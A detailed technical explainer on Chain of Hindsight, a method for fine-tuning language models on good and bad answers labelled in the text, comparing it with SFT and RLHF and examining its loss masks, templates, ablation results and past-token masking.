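# Training language models on contrasted good and bad answers without a reward model

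## Preference pairs, supervised fine-tuning and reward models

Developers of language models mostly collect human preferences as preference pairs, in which a judge has marked one of two answers to the same prompt as better. The model can learn to imitate the better answer, but the worse one is harder to use. A developer can discard it or use it to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. A simpler option is to train the language model on both answers, with words beside each that state how good it is, and later ask the model for a "good" answer. The best-known method of this kind is Chain of Hindsight (CoH), which Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel proposed in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) to avoid both the reward model and reinforcement learning.

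### Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model then gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the product of these, and its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

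$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before position $i$. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to raise this sum over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. To generate text, the software draws a token from the model's distribution, which depends on the text so far, then appends the token and repeats. The pretraining objective gives a token from a bad answer the same weight as a token from a good one.

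Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same training on chosen example answers. For a prompt $x$ and a chosen answer $y$ it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum usually includes only the answer's tokens. Askell, Bai and colleagues compared training objectives in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and found that leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss improved results significantly.

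Given preference pairs, SFT trains only on the preferred answers, so it doesn't use the information that one answer beat another. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the likelihood objective also doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong one of two synonyms.

How much information goes out with the rejected answers depends on the task. Askell and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters either to imitate the good answer of each pair or to score the good answer above the bad one, and then tested how well each picked out better answers. Where quality came in degrees, as with summaries, the models that had trained on both answers did far better. Where an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails them, the two did about equally well. So there is something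 in the bad answers worth having, at least for summaries and presumably for conversation. (The test was of recognising good answers, which is easier than writing them.)

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses both halves of the pair, in two steps. The first fits a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. Researchers typically take a language model, remove the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x, y)$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises

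$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a human prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of about 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two, the loss is 2.13. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score does not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

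Labels are expensive, so it helps to get many pairs from each labeling task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

In the second step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model $\pi_\theta$ to raise

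$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, here the SFT model. The second term penalizes the new model for moving away from it. An answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, points of reward. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over the new model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful.

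RLHF works, so any alternative has to be judged against it. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with supervised learning. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

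### Two reasons to avoid RLHF

Liu and colleagues object to RLHF on two grounds: the learned reward can be wrong, and reinforcement learning is hard to get working.

There is good evidence for the first. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against one reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labelers judge the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Their reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while humans preferred it 76.4% of the time.

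Some of this error comes from the labels, though, and no choice of training method removes it. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. A method that trains directly on the pairs inherits the same disagreements, but it avoids the thousands of updates that search for answers a faulty reward model overrates.

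The second complaint is about engineering. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in early experiments on GPT-2 (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they added a controller that changed $\beta$ during training to reach a target distance. PPO also needs a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a half-written answer. Stiennon and colleagues gave it a separate network so that its early updates would not damage the language model. Their setup therefore had four networks: the model in training, the value function, the reward model and the reference model. Reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. CoH instead uses the pretraining objective, so the software that pretrained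 a model can also fine-tune it.

### Where the contrast enters

RLHF uses the contrast between good and bad answers to train a reward model. Other methods put the contrast into the loss function. An unlikelihood loss adds a term that lowers the probability of dispreferred text. Direct preference optimization, a later and now common method, computes its loss on the preference pairs. CoH and related methods put the contrast into the training text, where the words "good" and "bad" appear next to the answers they describe, and train the model with ordinary next-token prediction.

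A model trained on text labelled as good or bad needs someone to supply a label along with the prompt, and its behaviour depends on what it has learned to do with that label. RLHF instead builds the preference into the model's default behaviour, so the user supplies only a prompt.

Feeding the outcome back in as an input is older than its use on preferences. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) applied it to robots that receive a reward only when they reach a goal. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot goes wide to the right. An ordinary algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each episode again with the intended goal replaced by one the robot actually reached, which turns a failure into a correct example of how to reach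 that other goal. In a toy task where the learner must flip bits one at a time to match a target, with no hint of how close it is, relabelling episodes this way raised the limit of a standard algorithm from 13 bits to 50.

Chain of Hindsight (CoH) takes the idea of "hindsight" from Hindsight Experience Replay, and Pieter Abbeel is an author of both papers. In both methods, a failure can serve as a training example. A bad summary, for instance, is a correct example of what should follow the words "a bad summary is". The analogy is loose because a robot's software can check where the puck went, while a summary needs a judge to rate it.

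For language models, the closest forerunner is CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues described in *CTRL* (2019). They trained a model on text that began with a control code $c$, a short tag for the kind of text, so the model learned $p(x \mid c)$ instead of $p(x)$, with the usual next-token loss. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) reports that CTRL has 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes, and that it produced positive or negative text when the code for reviews was followed by a high or low rating. Such a rating is very nearly a label for good and bad, except that it applies to the product under review and not to the writing.

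Reinforcement learning itself got the same treatment from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, again with Abbeel among the authors. They wrote out recorded episodes as sequences of states, actions and returns-to-go. The return-to-go is the total reward from the present step $t$ to the end of the episode $H$:

$$\text{rtg}_t = \sum_{i=t}^{H} r_i$$

A transformer, the same kind of network as GPT, learns to predict the next action from this sequence. To get good play, the user writes a high return at the start and lets the model continue. On Atari games and other standard tests of learning from recorded data, Chen and colleagues matched or beat the leading methods that learn without a model of the environment. Recent work still builds on the design, including *Decision Titan* (2026), which credits it with avoiding the instabilities of value estimation. *Return-to-Go Is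 More Than a Number* (2026) describes the model as ideally a family of policies, one for each return a user might request. However, nothing in the loss guarantees that the model will achieve a high return when a user requests one.

Conditional SFT fine-tunes a model on single answers, each preceded by its quality label. Liu and colleagues name Decision Transformer as the counterpart of this method. CoH differs by including another answer, with its own label, in the model's context.

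### The data and measures of the 2023 experiments

Liu and colleagues trained on a mixture of three collections of preference pairs. The smallest comes from *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They gathered about 21,500 comparisons, 98% of them on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and released 19,578, which Liu and colleagues used. Judges compared answers on accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and could see the sources for each answer.

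Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues are conversations between crowdworkers and a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two halves, each with over 40,000 training pairs according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). For the helpfulness half, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* reply, so their choice marks the bad answer. A bad answer in this data can therefore be unhelpful or harmful, and a reply that refuses everything is unhelpful but not harmful.

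The TL;DR collection contains Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The preference pairs come from a separate set of human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues count 64,832 of these, which a table in *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) traces to 21,111 posts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports 92,000 comparisons. Liu and colleagues drew on their three collections in proportion to size, so WebGPT probably supplied about a tenth of the pairs or less.

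They scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a generated summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is easy to compute and still in use; *HAEPO* (2025) lists it among its measures for TL;DR. But it is a poor guide to the models discussed here. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback. Part of the reason is that labelers often preferred the model's summary to the human-written one, while ROUGE rewards only resemblance to the human-written one.

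For dialogue, the automatic measure is how often a model picks the preferred conversation of a pair, where guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues describe the task simply as classifying which dialogue is preferred. A language model has no built-in way to make this choice, so the experimenter needs a rule. Askell and colleagues computed each text's average log-probability per token and counted the pair as correct if the preferred text scored higher. They used the average because a plain sum penalises long answers. Like their comparison of objectives, this measure tests whether a model can tell good answers from bad, so a model could do well on it and still write badly.

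The main base model was GPT-J 6B, an open six-billion-parameter model that Wang and Komatsuzaki released in May 2021. Liu and colleagues also used models from the OPT family. GPT-J had only been pretrained, so a fine-tuned model can beat it partly by learning what a Reddit summary looks like, which doesn't require preference data. SFT on the same data is therefore a more demanding baseline than GPT-J itself.

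## Turning a good and a bad answer into a training sequence

Chain of Hindsight, by Liu and colleagues, starts from a pretrained language model and a collection of answers that people have already rated. It repeatedly draws a batch of answers with their ratings, picks words that express the ratings, joins the words and answers into sequences, and takes a fine-tuning step on them. The model writes no answers of its own during training.

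Most of the work is formatting text, so small decisions matter a lot, such as which answer goes first, how to word the labels, and which tokens count towards the loss. Liu and colleagues changed some of these decisions between versions of their paper, and the final version describes some of them inconsistently.

### From a preference pair to a sequence

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is "What causes the tides?", the better answer is "Mostly the Moon's gravity." and the worse one is "Wind pushing on the sea." To turn the pair into a training sequence, the software needs a template, a pattern of feedback phrases with gaps for the answers. Liu and colleagues wrote a range of templates and drew one at random for each sequence. A plain one puts "Good:" before the better answer and "Bad:" before the worse. Others use longer phrases, such as "a good summary is:" and "a bad summary is:".

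The plain template can turn the pair into either of two sequences. Under the rule in the paper's later versions, the model learns to predict the answer tokens, shown in bold.

Good-first:

> What causes the tides? Good: **Mostly the Moon's gravity.** Bad: **Wind pushing on the sea.**

Bad-first:

> What causes the tides? Bad: **Wind pushing on the sea.** Good: **Mostly the Moon's gravity.**

When the model has to predict "Mostly" in the bad-first sequence, its context contains the question, a wrong answer, and text indicating that this answer is bad and that a good one follows. Working out what was wrong with the wind answer helps the model predict what comes next, so the ordinary next-token loss rewards it for doing so. Liu and colleagues hope the model will learn to identify and correct errors this way. The task is odder in the good-first sequence, where the model has to predict an answer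 worse than the Moon one.

Real pairs are often much more alike than these two answers. A model can then do well on the second answer by repeating words from the first. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by randomly hiding a few earlier tokens.

A sequence could hold more than two answers. If a labeler had ranked four answers to one prompt, for example, the sequence could contain all four, each with its own phrase. But two is usual, and the three datasets in the 2023 experiments consist of pairs.

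When someone uses the finished model, there is no earlier answer to compare with. The developer appends a positive feedback phrase to the prompt and lets the model continue. In Liu and colleagues' example command for running a chat server, this phrase is "An helpful answer:". The server inserts it before each reply, so the person chatting can type an ordinary question without knowing about the phrase.

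In normal use, the model is prompted with "What causes the tides? Good:". The good-first sequence starts with the same text, but in the bad-first sequence "Good:" comes after a bad answer. The bad-first sequence teaches the model to improve on a bad answer, so what it learns has to carry over to prompts that don't contain one. That could well happen, since the model uses the same parameters in both cases, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

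### The loss mask

Liu and colleagues keep the feedback phrases, such as "Good:", in the model's context but exclude them from the loss. The model is therefore trained to use these phrases but not to predict them.

There are two reasons for this. The software chooses the template and the order of the answers at random. If both orders are equally common, no model can give the first label more than a 50% probability on average, and training on that label would teach it nothing about the quality of answers. Training on the second label could do harm. After "Mostly the Moon's gravity." the next word in the good-first sequence is "Bad:", and a model that learned to predict it might finish a good reply and then give the user a bad one.

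To write the rule down, let $m_i$ be 0 if the token $x_i$ belongs to a feedback phrase and 1 if it doesn't. In this notation, the formula that Liu and colleagues published is

$$\log \prod_{i=1}^{n} m_i \, p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Read literally, this cannot be what they trained on. Every sequence contains at least one feedback phrase, so at least one factor is zero, and then the whole product is zero whatever the model predicts. The logarithm of zero is undefined (or minus infinity, if one prefers), and there is nothing for training to improve. They evidently meant the mask to switch off individual terms of the sum:

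$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Now a masked token contributes zero to the sum and doesn't affect the other terms. Keeping the product and moving $m_i$ into the exponent gives the same result, since any positive probability raised to the power zero is one. The error doesn't matter in practice, because training software computes the sum anyway.

The corrected formula excludes only feedback phrases from the loss, so the prompt would count along with the answers. The bold type in the tides example leaves the prompt out, as is usual in SFT. The difference is large for a TL;DR example, because the prompt is a whole Reddit post and each summary is a few dozen tokens long. If the prompt counts, most of the loss comes from predicting the post.

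### Three versions of the rule

A more serious question is which answers count toward the loss. In the February 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues trained the model to predict only the best answer in the sequence. Later versions use the rule above, which counts every token outside the feedback phrases, including those of the worse answer. But in the text of the final version, dated October 2023, they also describe a third rule, averaging the loss over the tokens of the last answer in the sequence. This rule agrees with the formula only if the sequence has a single answer and the prompt tokens don't count.

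The three rules lead to quite different training on the same two sequences.

| Rule | Good-first sequence | Bad-first sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer only | Predicts the better answer, with no other answer in context | Predicts the better answer after the worse one |
| Every token outside the feedback phrases | Predicts both answers | Predicts both answers |
| Last answer only | Predicts the worse answer after the better one | Predicts the better answer after the worse one |

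The February rule never trains the model to write the worse answer, which appears only as context. The last-answer rule trains the model only on the bad answer when the good one comes first. This difference matters to anyone worried about what a model learns from training on bad answers, but the final paper doesn't make clear which rule was used for the models it reports.

It helps to write out the terms. Let $y_w$ be the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one, as before. If both answers count, the bad-first sequence contributes, apart from the prompt,

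$$\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, \text{Bad:}) \; + \; \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x, \text{Bad:}, y_l, \text{Good:})$$

and the good-first sequence contributes

$$\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x, \text{Good:}) \; + \; \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, \text{Good:}, y_w, \text{Bad:})$$

Under the rule in the published formula, CoH includes conditional SFT, because the first term in each line involves only one answer. Only the second terms use the comparison, which distinguishes CoH from conditional SFT. Under the last-answer rule, the first terms drop out, and joined sequences alone would give the model no training in writing a good answer straight after the prompt, which is its task in use.

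In the published instructions for the code, Liu and colleagues describe a variant that trains on single labelled answers. They distinguish it from CoH as conditioning on feedback "but not predicting sequence of outputs". This hints that full CoH predicts both answers, but the instructions don't define the mask. Anyone reproducing the results from the written descriptions would have to choose a masking rule, and should probably try more than one.

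### Single answers in the training data

According to the same instructions, the default training data includes single answers as well as chains, a detail that the description of the algorithm tends to obscure. The script that prepares the data takes a list of forms to include. The defaults are "p" (a positive answer alone), "n" (a negative answer alone), and "pn" and "np" (the two joined in either order). An optional setting adds what Liu and colleagues call auxiliary feedback, which makes the collection larger and more varied.

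Suppose the script writes each pair once in each of the four default forms, and both answers count in the loss. The better answer then appears three times, twice directly after the prompt and its own label (in "p" and "pn") and once after the worse answer (in "np"). The worse answer's appearances follow the same pattern. Four of the six predictions are therefore conditional SFT, and two involve a comparison. Under the last-answer rule, there would be four predictions, two of each kind.

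Either way, at least half of a CoH model's training under these settings is conditional SFT. The single answers are included because they match the way people will use the model. Since the two methods share much of their training data, any advantage CoH shows over conditional SFT has to come from the joined sequences.

The instructions also show that by late March 2023 the software had switched from assembling sequences during training to generating them all beforehand. It stored them in a file, so a developer could see exactly what the model would read. By default, each sequence holds 1,024 tokens and each batch has 256 sequences. A joined sequence has to hold the prompt and two answers, which is no problem for summaries but could be one for long dialogues.

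### What the feedback phrases assert

A preference pair records only which of two answers was preferred, so the labels "Good:" and "Bad:" are stronger than the data supports. When both answers to a prompt are good, or both are bad, one of the labels is false.

Some templates use comparative phrases, such as "a worse summary is:". These phrases fit the data, which records only which of two answers is better, but they require a second answer for comparison. When the trained model is used, there is no second answer, so a developer has to use an absolute phrase like "a good summary is:". The model learned that phrase from pairs in which the answer labelled good was merely better than the other.

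The TL;DR data has about three comparisons for each post, so the same summary can get conflicting labels. Suppose labelers prefer summary A to summary B, and B to summary C. If each answer is labelled on its own, B appears in the training data once after "a bad summary is:" and once after "a good summary is:", with nothing to explain the difference. Joining the two answers of a pair into one sequence can supply the explanation, because B is bad when it follows a good summary A and good when it follows a bad summary C. This is perhaps the best argument for putting two answers into the context, although it applies only to the second answer in each sequence, since the first still has a label and nothing to compare with. A reward model can handle such cases by giving B a score between those of A and C.

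Using many templates should also help when the model is prompted after training. If every good answer in training followed the exact string "Good:", the model could learn to associate good answers with only that string. Varied phrases make it more likely to rely on what the words mean, which it learned in pretraining, so a new phrase such as "A helpful answer:" has a fair chance of working too.

In the appendix to the final version, Liu and colleagues print three templates with good and bad swapped, so that the phrase for a bad answer introduces the better answer and vice versa. If this is only a misprint, it is harmless. If the training script contained the same lines, some sequences taught the model the opposite of what was intended, and the damage would depend on how often the software drew them. In the worst case, a swapped template uses the same words as a correct one and is drawn just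 as often. The words "Good:" and "Bad:" would then come before better and worse answers equally often and carry no information about quality. If the swapped templates were mixed in with many correct ones, they would act as milder label noise.

A misprint seems more likely. The list consists of near-identical lines that differ in the placement of two words, and it is easy to make mistakes when typing out such a thing. But the appendix can't settle the question, because what counts is the template file that the training script used. (Some methods reverse labels on purpose, which is a different matter.)

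### Keeping ordinary text in the training mix

The labelled sequences are not all that the model trains on. Liu and colleagues add a second loss on ordinary text, with a weight of 1.5:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CoH}}(\theta) + 1.5 \, L_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{CoH}}$ is the masked loss on the labelled sequences, with its sign reversed so that lower is better. $L_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the usual next-token loss on text from the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text assembled by EleutherAI. GPT-J was pretrained on the Pile, so for this model the added term amounts to continued pretraining alongside the training on labelled sequences.

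The loss on ordinary text is meant to stop the model from losing its general abilities while it trains on a narrow set of summaries, answers and dialogues. Ouyang and colleagues had added a similar term to the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT after noticing that the model was getting worse at some standard language tasks. With a weight of 1.5, ordinary text contributes 60% of the total loss if both losses are averages per token and have about the same size.

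The next-token loss on the Pile partly serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF, but it applies to different text. On average, the next-token loss on a body of text equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the distribution of that text to the model's distribution. Minimising it therefore moves the model towards the Pile's distribution, with the strongest effect on the kinds of text that are most common in the Pile. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to the answers that the new model writes. Because the CoH loss doesn't measure how far those answers move from the base model's, a CoH model could in principle keep predicting the Pile very well while its answers after "Good:" became very different from anything the base model would have written.

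Liu and colleagues use C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, instead of the Pile in their repository's example command. The command is for LLaMA models, which they began supporting in June 2023 and found to perform better than GPT-J. The method apparently doesn't depend much on the choice of ordinary text, though they don't report a comparison.

### What happens when a component changes

Liu and colleagues changed these decisions one at a time and retrained the model to test which ones matter. They published the table of results in the February and March 2023 preprints, but not in the conference version. The rows below cover the construction of the sequence and the pretraining loss, and give the average ROUGE score for summaries and the accuracy at picking the preferred dialogue.

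| Setting | ROUGE average | Dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 26.90 | 78.8% |
| One phrase template | 24.78 | 60.6% |
| Five phrase templates | 25.79 | 64.5% |
| Fixed-length chains | 23.35 | 74.7% |
| Reversed order | 26.51 | 77.6% |
| No pretraining loss | 20.89 | 60.8% |

The table has no error bars, so the small differences are hard to interpret. If the dialogue test had 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 79% would be about 1.3 percentage points from the choice of test pairs alone. Different random seeds in training would add further variation, which nobody has reported. Reversing the order lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and ROUGE by 0.39, but the true effect could easily be zero. A fall of 18 points is much harder to explain by the choice of test pairs.

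Dropping the pretraining loss lowers ROUGE by 6.01 points, the largest drop in that column, and reduces dialogue accuracy to 60.8%. This is surprising at first, because the term was meant to protect abilities that the preference data doesn't cover, and these two tests use the kind of data the model trained on. The likely explanation is overfitting. A model with six billion parameters can memorise much of a small collection of answers, particularly when each answer appears in several sequences, and a steady supply of fresh ordinary text makes this harder. Whatever the mechanism, a large part of CoH's measured performance depends on a component unrelated to hindsight or contrast. One could add the same term to SFT or nearly any other method, so a comparison in which only CoH had it would mean very little.

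Using chains of a fixed length lowers ROUGE by 3.55 points and dialogue accuracy by 4.1 points. A plausible reason is that training then differs from use. With variable lengths, some sequences have only one answer, so the model is trained to write a summary from only the post and the label. If every sequence has two answers and the loss is applied to the second, the model never gets this training. This would plausibly hurt summaries more than dialogues, since the summary test requires the model to write an answer and the dialogue test only requires it to choose one.

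The order row shows only a small effect, but how to read it depends on the loss rule. These runs may have used the February rule, with the loss on the best answer only, and two answers per chain. If so, when the worse answer comes first, the model has it in context while it predicts the better one. When the better answer comes first, the model predicts it without seeing the worse one, which then affects no prediction that counts toward the loss. Reversing the order would in that case have removed the contrast from training with almost no drop in performance, which would be evidence against a method built on contrast. This inference fails if the default already mixed the two orders or if the loss covered both answers. The loss rule was also changing in these months, so a table from the early preprints may not describe the method in the final paper.

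In the template rows, cutting the full set of templates to five lowers dialogue accuracy by 14.3 points, and cutting it to one lowers accuracy by 18.2. ROUGE falls by only 1.11 and 2.12 points. Taken at face value, these results make varied wording one of the most important ingredients for dialogue, which fits the idea that a model trained on few templates learns their exact wording rather than their meaning. They also suggest that the rest of the method adds little on this test, since a model trained on proper chains of good and bad answers, but with a single template, scores only about ten points above chance.

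However, in the notes to a code update on 29 March 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that they had simplified the templates and kept similar performance. This may not contradict the table, since "simplified" might mean shorter phrases rather than fewer, or the simplified set might still have had more than five templates. The note gives no figures, so it can't overturn the table, but the table has no error bars and does not appear in the conference paper. A developer who wants to use CoH would do well to write many templates, since they take almost no effort, and to be wary of quoting 18 points as the loss from using only one.

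## Masking earlier tokens so that the model does not copy

When a training sequence contains two answers, the model can predict much of the second by repeating the first. Liu and colleagues try to discourage this by randomly hiding some of the earlier tokens during training, and in an early preprint they called the masking crucial for that purpose. A little masking seems to improve their scores. But they hid far too few tokens to stop a model from copying, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from something else.

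### The copying shortcut

For example, the worse answer in a pair might be "The tides come mostly from the Earth's gravity." and the better one "The tides come mostly from the Moon's gravity." In the bad-first sequence, the model can copy every word of the better answer except "Moon's" from the worse one. "Moon's" is also the only word that requires knowledge of tides and makes the answer better.

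Some invented numbers show how much a model gains by copying. With natural logarithms the loss comes out in nats, so a token with a probability of 8% costs about 2.5 nats, and one with a probability of 90% costs about 0.1. Suppose both answers have 50 tokens, 45 of which they share in the same order. If the model predicts each token at 2.5 nats without help from the other answer, the second answer costs 125 nats. If it copies the shared tokens at 0.1 nats each, the cost is

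$$45 \times 0.1 + 5 \times 2.5 = 17$$

The loss has fallen by 86%, and the model has learned nothing about what makes an answer good. Learning about quality pays much less. A model that halved the cost of the five differing tokens would save only another 6 nats or so. (The figure of 17 is a little generous. A model that puts 90% on repeating the earlier word has only 10% left for every alternative, so the five departures might cost about 5 nats each and the total would be nearer 30. The incentive is much the same.)

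Liu and colleagues give the HH dialogues as their example of pairs with similar answers. The two conversations in such a pair should be identical up to the replies the worker chose between. If the software joins whole conversations, the second one begins by repeating the first word for word, and the repeated part can be several turns long. Two summaries of one Reddit post probably overlap less, though they will share names and facts.

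Copying lowers the loss because the second answer repeats most of the first. But predicting a token by copying doesn't teach the model to answer a prompt on its own.

Copying matters more when more of the training answers have another answer earlier in their context. If the four default forms are equally common and every answer counts in the loss, only two in six answers come after another one, so the shortcut wastes some of the training data and leaves the rest as useful as before. A stronger habit of copying could still do harm in a long chat, where the model's own earlier replies stay in the context, each after the same positive phrase.

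### How a transformer copies

A transformer moves information between positions through attention heads, which let one position read from earlier ones. Some heads specialise in copying. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an *induction head* raises the probability of B.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the process takes two layers. In the first, the position that holds B stores the information that the token before it was A. In the second, the position that holds the new A attends to the position with A stored as its predecessor and retrieves B. In the tides pair, such a head retrieves "from" at the second "mostly" by attending to the "from" that followed the first.

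*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives causal evidence that models depend on these heads. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference. An ordinary model has several induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 in 1.7-billion-parameter models, counted by having the models read random sequences that repeat once.

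Ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at copying. In the training data for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a model could correctly predict 31.7% of the tokens (13.2 of 41.7 billion) by finding an earlier match and repeating what came next. GPT-J had therefore almost certainly learned to copy before it was fine-tuned on preferences. With the invented numbers, its loss on the second answer would start near 17 nats rather than 125.

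Copying can help CoH because it concentrates the second answer's loss on the words that differ between the answers, which must contain any difference in quality. These words account for 12.5 of the remaining 17 nats. However, the first answer in the sequence still contributes 125 nats, so if both answers count, the second supplies only 12% of the loss on answers. For similar pairs, the comparison between answers therefore has little weight in training.

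### Hiding earlier tokens at random

Past-token masking makes some of the earlier tokens unavailable to copy. For each token $x_j$ the software draws a number $h_j$, which is 1 with probability $\eta$ and 0 otherwise. A token with $h_j = 1$ disappears from the context of every later prediction. With $m_i$ as the loss mask from before, training raises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p_\theta\big(x_i \mid \{x_j : j < i,\; h_j = 0\}\big)$$

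The model still has to predict each hidden token, but it cannot use that token to predict later ones. If $\eta$ is 0.15 and the earlier answer has 50 tokens, about seven or eight of them are hidden while the model predicts the second answer.

Three different masks are now at work in the same sequence, and the word "mask" in descriptions of CoH can mean any of them.

| Mask | Effect | When it applies |
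|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | Hides all later tokens, so the model cannot look ahead | Training and use |
| Loss mask | Hides nothing, but leaves some predictions out of the loss | Training |
| Past-token masking | Hides a random share of the earlier tokens | Training |

The loss mask leaves a feedback phrase such as "Good:" visible to the model, but past-token masking can hide the word "Good". The model then has to predict an answer without a label showing whether it is good or bad. Liu and colleagues' description does not exempt feedback phrases from past-token masking, so at a rate of 15%, a one-token label would be hidden about one time in seven.

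### Forgetful Causal Masking

The technique began as a way to improve pretraining. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2022) call it Forgetful Causal Masking (FCM) in *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models*. Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both that paper and the CoH paper.

In 2022, the motive for masking tokens at random was to get language models to use distant tokens as well as recent ones, not to prevent copying. The hypothesis was that models attend too much to the most recent tokens. This could also apply to a CoH sequence, where the prompt is far back and the recent text is often the other answer.

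Liu, Geng and colleagues trained models with the same design as PaLM, a Google language model, on 180 billion tokens of web text, with and without masking. They tested them on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt. Masking raised the average score from 55.7 to 59.2 for a model with one billion parameters and from 61.6 to 64.0 for one with eight billion. After fine-tuning on the tasks, masking raised the smaller model's score from 67.0 to 68.7 and the larger model's from 80.7 to 83.1. Masking adds no computation because it only changes which positions the attention heads may read.

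Several details of that work matter for CoH. The software always leaves the marker at the start of the text visible, since otherwise an early prediction could have no context. It hides tokens by blocking attention to them. Replacing them with a special mask token lowered the average from 59.2 to 57.4, probably because such a token never appears when the model is in use.

The masking rate also varied from one sequence to the next. The text describes a rate drawn at random between 0 and 15%, so that some sequences are nearly complete, as they will be when the model is used. The published formula instead hides each token with a fixed probability. The comparison for the smaller model follows.

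| Masking rate in pretraining | SuperGLUE, no examples | SuperGLUE, one example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| Fixed at 10% | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| Fixed at 15% | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| Between 0 and 10% | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Between 0 and 15% | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Between 0 and 30% | 57.3 | 55.5 |

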